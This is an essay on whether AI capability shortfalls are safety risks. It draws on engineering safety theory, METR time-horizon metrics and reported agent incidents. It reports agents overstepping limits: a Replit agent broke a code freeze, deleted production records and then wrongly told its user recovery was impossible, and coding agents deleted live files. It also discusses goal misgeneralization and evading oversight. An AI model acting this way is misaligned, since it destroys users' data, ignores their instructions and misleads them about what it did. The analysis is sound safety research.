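# Capability Shortfalls as a Source of AI Safety Risk, and How Safety Relates to Overall Performance

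## What capability, reliability and safety mean, and the two questions

AI systems can cause harm when people misuse them or when they pursue aims their makers never intended. A more ordinary source of harm is a system that is not good enough at its task and so misreads a situation, loses track of an instruction or acts on a wrong guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups unreliability and loss of human control under "malfunctions", although the two raise rather different worries.

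A fictional case shows why capability, reliability and safety are hard to distinguish. A bookkeeper at a small firm asks an AI assistant to move invoices more than two years old into an archive and leave the current ones alone. Within an hour, the assistant has deleted the current invoices, and the firm has no backup.

At least three faults could have led to this. The assistant may have misread the folder's name, since the firm keeps this year's invoices under the label "old layout" and the assistant took "old" to describe the invoices. It may have lost the bookkeeper's warning, because an assistant of this kind works from a running text of limited length, and on a long job the software around it may cut or condense the earliest part, which held the warning. Or it may have understood what the folder held and still had the warning in view, but deleted the files anyway because the disk was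 full and clearing space let it finish the job. Each fault leaves the bookkeeper with the same empty folder, and real agents have caused similar losses. But the remedies differ, since better reading of folder names would fix the first fault and not the third.

### The terms

A model is the computer program at the core of such an assistant. It takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. Developers make it mostly by training it on data instead of writing out rules. An AI system joins one or more models to other parts, such as a chat window or a content filter. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent does this with little or no human oversight. The invoice assistant is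 an agent, whereas a chatbot that only listed which files to move would have left the last check to the bookkeeper. A benchmark is a standard test, usually a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them.

A capability is what a system can do when it performs well, and researchers usually measure it as average success on a set of tasks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a stricter definition from philosophy, under which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Whether a system tried is hard to check because evaluators observe only its performance, and a system can perform poorly either because it lacks the capability or because it has the capability but did something else.

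A capability shortfall is a gap between what a task requires and what the system can do, whether in perception, memory, knowledge or judgement. It depends on both the system and the task. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) presents a method that estimates each ability separately, works out how much of each the job requires, and predicts performance by comparing the two. Archiving invoices takes hardly any mathematics and a fair amount of care over folder names, so the bookkeeper would learn very little from a high mathematics score.

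Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in task performance. For example, two assistants might be equally able to tell old invoices from new, but the more risk-prone one could still lose more files.

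A competence failure is a harm that the same system, with the same aims, would have avoided if it had been more capable. The misread folder and the lost instruction both qualify. The deliberate deletion seems not to, though even that case can be unclear. Perhaps the assistant deleted the files because it assumed the firm kept backups, a bad guess that a more capable assistant might have checked.

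Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs across repeated runs and changed conditions. An assistant that files correctly nine days out of ten is capable but not reliable, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds no guarantee that improving capability improves reliability. Alignment is the work of making a system's behaviour, goals and values match what people intend. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues define its opposite, misalignment, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. This definition covers the deliberate deletion but not the misread folder.

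Harm is the damage itself, such as lost invoices and customers whom nobody can now bill. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, such as permission to delete files that have no backup. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that has proposed standard terms for the field, similarly distinguishes "AI incidents", where harm has occurred, from "AI hazards", where it could. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a year's invoices may be a bigger risk than a one-in-ten chance of misfiling a receipt. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm when the system is used. Reliability often improves safety, but an assistant could also delete the same wrong folder every time. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) treats reliability and safety as distinct.

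### The two questions

The invoice case suggests that a lack of ability can itself be a safety risk, since misreading the folder harmed the firm just as much as deliberately deleting the files would have. But every tool sometimes fails, and if each failure counted as a safety problem, the term would stop being useful. Few people would call a clumsy translation unsafe, for example. A lack of ability can also prevent harm, because an assistant that cannot work out how to delete a file will not delete the wrong one. Whether a given shortfall is dangerous seems to depend on what the system has permission to do and how much its users leave to it, so the question is partly empirical.

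Safety and ability are hard to score separately. Suppose a tester gives each of several assistants 100 filing jobs and counts the jobs that end with no current invoice lost. An assistant that does nothing scores 100. So does one that files everything correctly, partly because it is good at reading folder names. The score therefore reflects both restraint and skill. The tester could try to remove the effect of skill by keeping only the jobs in which the assistant has already shown that it can tell the folders apart. Any remaining losses would then point to a lost instruction or to propensity. But this score would predict damage less well, even though it measures disposition better, because it leaves out the accidents that a weaker assistant would cause in a real office, which the bookkeeper also cares about.

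### Why rapid progress does not settle the first question

AI models are improving fast, so one might expect the first question to stop applying. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks a measure it calls the time horizon. In a January note, one of the measure's main authors at METR (2026) estimated its growth at about sixfold in nine months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still rising fast and getting harder to measure.

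A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and times them. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the humans took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. A 27-hour horizon therefore means that a model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert 27 hours, not that the model works alone for 27 hours.

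In simplified form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the time an expert needs, h the 50% horizon, and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Users who want better odds must settle for shorter tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates human task times from the performance of models, put the 80% horizon of the leading models of late 2025 at about 40 minutes, roughly a third of their two-hour horizon at 50%. If that ratio carried over to a 27-hour horizon, the 80% horizon would be nine hours and the 98% horizon about an hour and a quarter.

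The 98% figure is only an illustration. In its January note on the method's limits, METR warns that such a simple curve does not fit the top and bottom of the range separately, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Still, the order of magnitude matters, because METR also says in the note that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. In these jobs, reliability is critical and the result is hard to check, as is arguably the case when deleting a firm's records.

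A 50% success rate also doesn't show which tasks the model will fail. METR found that GPT-5, an August 2025 model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. The rate doesn't show how bad the failures are either. An assistant that stops halfway to ask a question and one that wipes the folder can both score zero. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that a model may reach 50% by succeeding fully on some runs and failing catastrophically on others.

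Progress makes any fixed job safer. Under the simplified curve, with the steepness that the *BRIDGE* ratio implies, a model with a two-hour horizon fails about one time in 24 on a filing job that takes a person ten minutes, and a model with a 27-hour horizon fails about one time in 600. If people kept giving models ten-minute jobs, shortfalls would matter less each year, though at the lower rate a million such jobs a day would still produce about 1,600 failures.

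People assign more demanding jobs to AI systems as the systems improve. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe a sharp increase in the deployment of agents during 2025 and a parallel rise in their autonomy. If the bookkeeper responds to a better assistant by handing over the whole year-end accounts, a 27-hour job, the chance of failure returns to one half and the stakes of each run are much higher. The METR note predicts that failures on longer tasks will also be more complex, so people will have to do more work to fix each one. On this view, shortfalls persist because users keep assigning work close to the limit of what the models can do. The extent to which this happens depends on users' choices, and a cautious firm could choose otherwise.

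Ability is also uneven. The January note puts time horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because of poor perception, and telling one folder from another on a screen is roughly that sort of task. More recent models have not closed every gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both tests are demanding, since they hold models to the standards of an organisation's own staff, and failing them is very different from causing harm. But the results show that a model can lead the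 general rankings and still lack the abilities a particular job requires.

### Rank correlation

Much of the evidence on the second question comes from comparisons across many models. Researchers give each model a capability score, which summarises its results on several general ability tests, and a score on a safety test. They then check whether the models rank in the same order on both scores. Spearman's rank correlation, or rho, measures this agreement on a scale from −1 to +1. Identical orders give +1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and a value near 0 means that a model's place in one order barely helps predict its place in the other.

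Here are five imaginary models with two imaginary safety tests. Ranks are in brackets.

| Model | Capability score | Safety test X | Safety test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 (1) | 88 (2) | 52 (4) |
| B | 80 (2) | 91 (1) | 71 (1) |
| C | 70 (3) | 75 (3) | 58 (3) |
| D | 60 (4) | 60 (5) | 49 (5) |
| E | 50 (5) | 66 (4) | 66 (2) |

When there are no ties, rho is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks and n is the number of models. For test X, four models' ranks differ by one and the fifth's are the same, so S is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. For test Y, the differences are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3, so S is 20 and rho is 0. Test X's ranking is therefore close to the capability ranking, while test Y's reflects something else, or perhaps only noise.

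Rho uses only rank order, so it ignores how large the gaps between models are and how well any model performs in absolute terms. Five models could have a rho of +1 even if the best of them lost invoices in 40 jobs out of 100. A high rho can also arise by chance when the sample is small. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and eight of those give a rho of 0.8 or higher against any fixed ranking, so two unrelated tests would agree that well about one time in fifteen.

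A high rho also does not show why the two scores are correlated. Greater ability may prevent accidents, or passing the safety test may itself require ability. Developers may also put more safety work into their strongest models, which would make the two scores rise together even if ability did not improve safety.

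## Engineering and conceptual arguments about incompetence as a hazard

Long before AI agents existed, engineers building aircraft, reactors and chemical plants had to ask whether poor performance is a safety problem. They found that a machine can do great harm even when every part works as specified, and that frequent failures don't necessarily hurt anyone.

### Reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe

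*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Reliability in this sense depends on a specification, so it differs slightly from the consistency across repeated runs that researchers look for in AI agents.

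Nancy Leveson uses the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an unsafe system made of reliable parts. When its landing legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The onboard software interpreted these signals as touchdown, which is what its engineers understood them to mean, and shut off the descent engines too early, causing the spacecraft to crash. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, but the designers had not thought through how the two would interact.

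Leveson also argues that something unreliable can be safe, using human operators as an example. Operators who ignore procedure are unreliable by definition. Sometimes this causes an accident, and sometimes it prevents one because the procedure was wrong for the circumstances. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators followed the instructions from their training, which contributed to the accident. Similarly, a fail-safe machine, which enters a harmless state whenever something breaks, may stop constantly without injuring anyone. She concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

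Her example of a car's brakes comes closer to a capability shortfall. A driver brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes worked as well as their design allowed, so nobody would say they failed, but the situation required more. An AI model could likewise perform as well as its developers promised and still not be good enough for the job it is given. The lander also had no failed part, but its software was inadequate for the task. It would have kept the engines on if it had compared the leg signals with the spacecraft's altitude.

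Leveson also separates requirements, which come from a system's purpose, from constraints on how it may achieve that purpose. For an AI assistant that files invoices, archiving the old ones is a requirement, and leaving the current ones alone is a constraint. The two often conflict. The best protections against the accidental detonation of a nuclear bomb also make it less likely to detonate when someone wants it to, and an assistant that asks before every deletion will get less filing done. Greater reliability can also make accidents worse. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure, so it does more damage when it does burst. Similarly, an assistant that rarely fails could be given bigger jobs, where its failures would do more damage.

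Reliability still matters to safety, but on this argument safety is a property of the whole system, including the people in it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that employees can do their own jobs very reliably while compromising safety. When a ferry left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people, the captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light, so he could only assume that someone had shut them. A more skilful captain with the same information might also have sailed.

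### Hazards in a system with no faults

Car makers met this problem when they began to rely on sensors and software to watch the road. An older series of standards deals with faults in a car's electronics, but a car without faults can still brake for something that isn't there. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), addresses such cases. The causes it covers include an inability to perceive the surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to changed conditions, both especially relevant to machine learning.

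A "performance insufficiency" is a limit on technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition triggers it. In one of ISO's examples, a car's automatic emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The insufficiency is the car's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever caused the misidentification at that spot. Harm follows only if sudden braking is dangerous in that setting, perhaps because a lorry is close behind, and nobody can bring the situation under control in time.

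Some accidents happen only when two shortfalls coincide. ISO describes a highway assistant that steers the car while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. An accident requires the steering to meet a condition it handles badly while the driver is inattentive and the camera is in conditions where it misses the inattention. The bookkeeper's loss was similar. The label "old layout" was the triggering condition, poor reading of labels was the insufficiency, and the missing backup made the deletion permanent.

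The approach works best when engineers can say in advance where a system will operate. An automated driving system has an "operational design domain", the conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain roads or speeds. An assistant that people may ask to do almost anything on a computer has no comparable boundary, so engineers would find it hard even to begin listing its triggering conditions.

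### Risk as a list of scenarios

To say how much a shortfall matters, engineers need a measure of risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, build theirs on three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario s gets a probability p and an amount of damage x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

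They reject the common formula "probability times consequence" because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever the products match. Here are the chances of each outcome on a single job for two imaginary filing assistants.

| Outcome | Loss | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfiled receipt | £20 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| Half-finished job that someone must redo | £100 | 0 | 0.300 |
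| Current invoices deleted | £40,000 | 0.001 | 0 |
| No loss | £0 | 0.899 | 0.100 |

An ordinary test of ability would rank A far above B, since A finishes about 90 jobs in 100 without any loss and B finishes only 10. Yet both have an expected loss of £42 a job. Kaplan and Garrick would instead plot the chance of losing at least a given amount. The chance of losing £20 or more is 0.101 with A and 0.9 with B, while the chance of losing £40,000 or more is 0.001 with A and zero with B. The two curves cross, and a firm that could not survive losing its invoices might reasonably choose B, even though it finishes far fewer jobs without loss.

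Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the difference between hazard and risk with the ocean, which is much riskier to cross in a rowboat than in the liner Queen Elizabeth. They write this as risk = hazard / safeguards, which is more of a slogan than an equation, to express that safeguards can make a risk small but never zero. Simple awareness counts as a safeguard, because a hole in the road is less dangerous to a driver who knows about it. This is a fairly direct reason to treat incompetence as a source of risk, because an agent that doesn't realise what a folder contains lacks a safeguard that a more perceptive agent would have.

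The method's weak point is that nobody can list every scenario. Critics of a well-known reactor safety study worried about accidents its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a category for all other scenarios and estimating its probability, partly from the fact that none of them has happened yet. They add that the analysis of any alternative to the reactor has the same gap. Similarly, a bookkeeper who files invoices by hand can also lose them in unforeseen ways. Estimating the probability of unlisted scenarios would be less reliable for AI agents, because a new model has a short record and an agent with broad access to a computer can do many things that nobody has listed.

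### AI systems that do not do their job

Discussions of AI ethics were slow to take up this sort of hazard. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argued that scholars, journalists and policymakers tended to assume that AI products worked and to worry about the consequences if they did. The paper selected 283 cases between 2012 and 2021, from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. Michigan's MIDAS system, for example, falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In another case, Google's search engine answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things *not* to do.

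Raji and colleagues sorted such failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures that emerge after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. They selected cases in which something had gone wrong, so their collection illustrates the forms harm takes but cannot show how common it is. They also called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature". Progress since 2022 has made that view outdated, but their argument about broken products does not depend on it.

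Impossible tasks complicate the notion of a capability shortfall. For example, some researchers have claimed to infer "criminality" from a person's face. There is no plausible link between faces and criminality for a model to learn, so a better model would not help, and the mistake was to attempt the task at all.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced a taxonomy of functionality failures and listed "product functionality issues" among the risks from malfunctions. According to the report, part of the danger is that people who misunderstand what a system can do may rely on it too much and be harmed when it fails.

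*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats mistakes as one of four kinds of risk from artificial general intelligence. It uses that term for AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The other three kinds are misuse, in which the user intends harm; misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend; and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems. A mistake is a harmful output from a system that did not know the output would be harmful. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.

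Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to cover any information present in the system or its training process, including information the system cannot put into words but researchers could detect in its internal activity. Under this definition, an assistant that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. A loan model that marks down minority applicants is misaligned, because the bias is inside the model. The misread invoice folder could be either a mistake or misalignment. If the assistant's internal activity registered that "old layout" held current files and the assistant deleted them anyway, it would probably count as misaligned, even without anything resembling a decision to disobey.

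Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, so a major part of their remedy is to make AI systems more capable. They also suggest keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, using a "shield" to check its actions first, and deploying it in stages. But they set mistakes aside for the rest of the paper. They argue that ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and that defences strong enough to stop an attacker should also stop an accident. They consider severe harm more plausible in two settings: military applications, where competition may push people to deploy AI despite the risks, and research that creates a dangerous technology before anyone understands the danger.

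This argument is reasonable for the harms it addresses, which are large enough to significantly harm humanity. It has little bearing on smaller harms, such as a false fraud accusation or a lost year of invoices. It also depends on people continuing to apply safety engineering to AI systems, but the bookkeeper's firm had neither a safeguard nor a backup.

In 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for advice on three kinds of security risk from AI agents: attacks, deliberately planted backdoors, and harmful behaviour by models that nobody has tampered with. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Stephan Rabanser and four colleagues argue that unreliability belongs in the third category and is a security vulnerability even without an attacker. Their evidence includes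 their own tests of 14 models, in which reliability improved far more slowly than accuracy.

Security is supposed to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and data. An agent that deletes a working database makes it unavailable, whatever the cause. The Princeton University group also imagines an airline's customer service agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. This agent does not enforce the airline's policy and would be easy to exploit, since a customer who asked twice would have an 84% chance of getting the refund if the attempts were independent.

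Calling this a security problem is partly a choice of definition, because it groups harms by their effect on the system and ignores their cause. This grouping is useful in practice because limited permissions and an undo function reduce the damage from both attacks and accidents. Its drawback is that it overlooks intent, since an attacker looks for the input that does the most damage, and the same weakness may therefore be much more likely to cause a disaster under attack than through ordinary error.

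### Would more ability have avoided the harm?

These arguments leave open how to tell incompetence from bad aims. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano proposes that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, whether or not it succeeds. If an assistant goes to buy apples because it thinks its user likes them, when the user actually prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned. An aligned assistant might also misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but would not make it more aligned. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific term "intent alignment".

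This distinction gives a counterfactual test for competence failures. A harm counts as one if more of the relevant ability would have prevented it, with the system's aims, instructions and permissions unchanged. If an assistant knowingly deleted the invoices to free up disk space, the deletion was not a competence failure, because a more capable assistant with the same aims would still have deleted them.

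*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) classifies failures by the agent's objective as well as its action. In one example, an agent assigned to fix a storage overflow runs a command that deletes the production database. The paper calls this "capability misuse" if the agent is still trying to free up space, and "task drift" if it has adopted data destruction as its objective. Even an agent that is still trying to free up space may not have made an error of competence, though. More ability would help an agent that failed to recognise the database, but not one that recognised it and gave it no weight.

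The test is hard to apply when the mistake is about what the user wants, because working that out is itself an ability. This seems harmless in the case of the apples, where a more perceptive assistant would have bought oranges. But a system that infers its user's wishes from the user's behaviour could start from a badly wrong assumption about how people behave, then skilfully act on a completely false picture of what the user wants. Its behaviour would fit both the description that it is trying to do what the user wants but misunderstands, and the description that it is trying to do something else. More ability should prevent the harm if the first description is right, but might make things worse if the second is.

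Christiano acknowledges that his definition is "extremely imprecise" and that "what H wants", where H is the user, is even more problematic than "trying". The way the system responds to correction might help tell the two descriptions apart. He expects an aligned AI to try to clarify its user's preferences, weighing how important the decision is against how annoying a question would be. But judging when to ask also takes skill, and he accepts that an aligned AI could get this wrong.

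Training raises a similar difficulty. Shah and colleagues describe "goal misgeneralization", in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations. In one of their scenarios, developers reward a coding system according to how many of its changes they deploy, and it learns to aim for deployment instead of good code. The trained system has the wrong goal, and extra ability would help it get poor code past its reviewers, though its failure to learn the right goal could also be seen as a capability shortfall.

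It is also unclear how much extra ability the test should assume. With enough ability, a system could avoid nearly any accident. A sufficiently perceptive assistant, for example, might have guessed that its user was at a funeral. But no amount of ability would be enough to infer criminality from faces. A usable test needs a fixed comparison, such as a careful professional with the same information. It also needs a system with recognisable aims. Christiano notes that if an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with its user, asking whether it is aligned with that user may be meaningless.

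Finally, greater ability can create new dangers. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) contrasts harms from incompetence with "harms from misdirected competence" and argues that reducing the first can increase the second. A model that invents fewer facts will spread less misinformation, but if its aims are bad, which is hard to rule out, the same improvement may make it better at evading oversight. The counterfactual test covers only one past harm, so it leaves out any new ones that greater ability would make possible.

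For these reasons, the test seems more useful for finding remedies than for sorting every accident into one of two categories. Reading the label more accurately, keeping a backup, and requiring approval for deletions would each have saved the invoices, but only the first would be an improvement in the model's ability.

### When an error becomes a safety problem

One worry is that "safety" would lose its meaning if it covered every error. "Alignment" has already been used this broadly. Jha and colleagues describe a usage they call "task reliability", in which a system is misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent possible output in at least one respect, so a system that translates clumsily is misaligned. If people used "safety" in the same way, safety and capability scores would measure the same thing by definition, and developers could present any product improvement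 as safety work. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside partly for a practical reason, which is that many people are already working to make AI more capable.

Engineers reply that a shortfall becomes a safety problem because of its consequences. Under ISO's definition, a limit on capability counts as a performance insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to guard against foreseeable misuse. Until someone establishes this, the insufficiency is only "potential". The standard's goal is the absence of *unreasonable* risk, so it permits tolerable errors. Whether an error is tolerable depends mostly on how severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, and how many people are exposed to it.

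How much harm a malfunction does depends on what the device is for. Users could switch off Nest Labs' smoke and carbon monoxide detector by waving at it. Raji and colleagues recount that the company found the sensor could also deactivate the detector unintentionally, which led to a recall in 2014. Google acknowledges that people can accidentally trigger the wave controls on its other home products too. Stopping music because someone walked past is a nuisance, but silencing a carbon monoxide alarm for the same reason could kill people.

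Whether a mistake can be undone depends largely on how the model is deployed. The Princeton University group considers undo mechanisms especially critical when an agent's output takes effect without human review. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when it acts alone.

Even a modest error rate can harm many people when a system is used on a large population. Raji and colleagues describe how the testing company ETS used voice recognition in 2015 to look for cheating in English exams taken by international students in Britain. ETS classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office started cancelling visas without having an expert check the quality of the evidence. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates applied to the tests classed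 as invalid, between about 340 and 10,000 of those results were wrong. The same errors would have done much less damage if the Home Office had used the software only to choose recordings for a person to listen to.

This reply does not produce a sharp boundary. ISO defines unreasonable risk by what society considers unacceptable in a given context, and people disagree about that. Small errors can also accumulate. One misfiled receipt hardly matters, but a year of them could leave a firm's accounts in disarray, and a rule based only on the severity of each error would miss the problem.

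It also follows that nobody can identify all of a model's safety problems by examining the model alone. Shah and colleagues make this point about mistakes, which they say require looking at the wider setting in which people use the system. For example, the developer of a translation model may not know whether a customer will use it for hotel reviews or for medicine dosage instructions, where the same clumsy sentence could lead someone to take the wrong amount.

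## Reports of deployed agents that broke instructions or misjudged their situation

Since 2025, a number of people have described losing data to an AI agent in much the way the fictional bookkeeper lost the invoices. Five of these cases drew wide attention. The counterfactual test (whether more ability would have prevented the harm) gives a firm answer for only one of the five, because real reports often leave out details that an invented example can specify.

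### Misread folders and a lost instruction

The clearest case happened in September 2026 and involved Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, which writes and runs software on its user's computer. A developer was using it to repair a program for analysing historical stock-options data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that most of the repairs succeeded, but that a problem arose during a job to rebuild a test environment.

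*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("'I broke something.' Claude confessed after deleting 48,000 files"; Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. By the developer's analysis, the script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the live project they led to.

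The script finished in 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 were in the old mirror, and the developer counted the other 48,218 as live files. The script also damaged the folder where Git, a program that records every version of a project, kept the local history. SC Media UK describes that history as unrecoverable, and the developer admitted having no current copy on another machine. Neither account reports that the developer recovered the files.

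The agent could run commands on files well outside the mirror. Claude Code has a sandbox mode that limits which files its commands can reach, but Antipov notes that on Windows it works only with an additional Linux component. The missing safeguards were a working sandbox, a remote copy and a check of the script before it ran.

This looks like a competence failure. The agent was trying to do its assigned task, and it would have deleted only 7,332 files if it had recognised the junctions. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the developer had told the agent to modify only the copy. Antipov's more detailed account doesn't include this instruction. If the developer gave it, the deletion was also a constraint violation, but the agent seems to have mistaken the files for part of the copy, so recognising the junctions would still have prevented the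 loss.

Other users have reported similar mistakes. The developer yurukusa, who publishes a safety add-on for Claude Code, lists an earlier case in which the agent followed a junction and deleted a user's entire directory. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* described an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error. A user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* that it had erased about 240 gigabytes, including files from folders the user had earlier moved to another drive. The cause of that loss is unclear, but in the first two cases a name or link did not lead where the agent assumed, much as happened with the bookkeeper's "old layout" folder.

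William Baude's case is harder to diagnose. In November 2026, Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of constitutional law notes, then went to lunch. While he was away, Claude deleted his syllabus for the current term and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. According to 新浪网's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina, Claude left him a message saying that it had found a wrong page reference, failed to correct it, and deleted the files by accident. Baude had not noticed the deletion before Claude reported it. Claude also asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox, the online storage service, or wanted it to try. He recovered everything.

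Claude evidently had permission to delete files unrelated to the job, when access to the old notes alone would have been enough. Deleting a syllabus does not help with page numbers or serve any other obvious aim, so incompetence is the likelier explanation. But outsiders cannot tell which ability was lacking. Cross points out that Baude has not disclosed which Claude model he used or how it reached his files, so the cause could be a misread instruction or a bug in the file-handling tools, which even a more capable model might not have avoided.

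An agent can also fail because it has lost an instruction. In February 2026, an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers, deleted emails belonging to a security researcher at Meta. The newsletter *guardrails and workflows* cites PCMag's report, whose headline called the deletion accidental. One explanation is that the software shortened the agent's running text, as it may do on a long job, and removed the researcher's instruction in the process.

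If so, the loss was a competence failure, since an agent with the same aims and a better memory would have followed the instruction. The fix might still be outside the model, such as software that never condenses the user's limits or a mail program that requires the owner's confirmation before deleting in bulk. But if the instruction was still in view and the agent deleted the emails anyway, a better memory would not have helped. The inbox would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the exact text the model had in front of it when it issued the command, which a headline saying "accidentally" does not provide.

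### Agents that acted against a standing rule

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a Replit agent that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. Fortune reported that he had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system was to change. The agent ran commands against the live database anyway and deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked when its queries came back empty and had violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval.

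Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development should never have been able to delete production data. Developers build and test software in the development environment, and customers depend on the production one. The freeze was supposed to protect production, but it evidently did not block the agent's commands. Masad announced automatic separation of the development and production databases, better tools for restoring earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

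Fortune's account is consistent with two explanations of the agent's behavior. The agent may have taken the empty results as a sign that the database was already empty or broken, in which case a more careful diagnosis would have saved the records. But the freeze applied whatever state the database was in, and the agent may have known about the freeze and given it little weight. Better diagnostic skill would not make such an agent more obedient, and it might break the next freeze for some other reason.

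The agent's second mistake is easier to classify. It told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version of the database would not work, but he then recovered the data himself. He thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. Either would be a capability shortfall, in calibration or in knowledge. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost the data for good.

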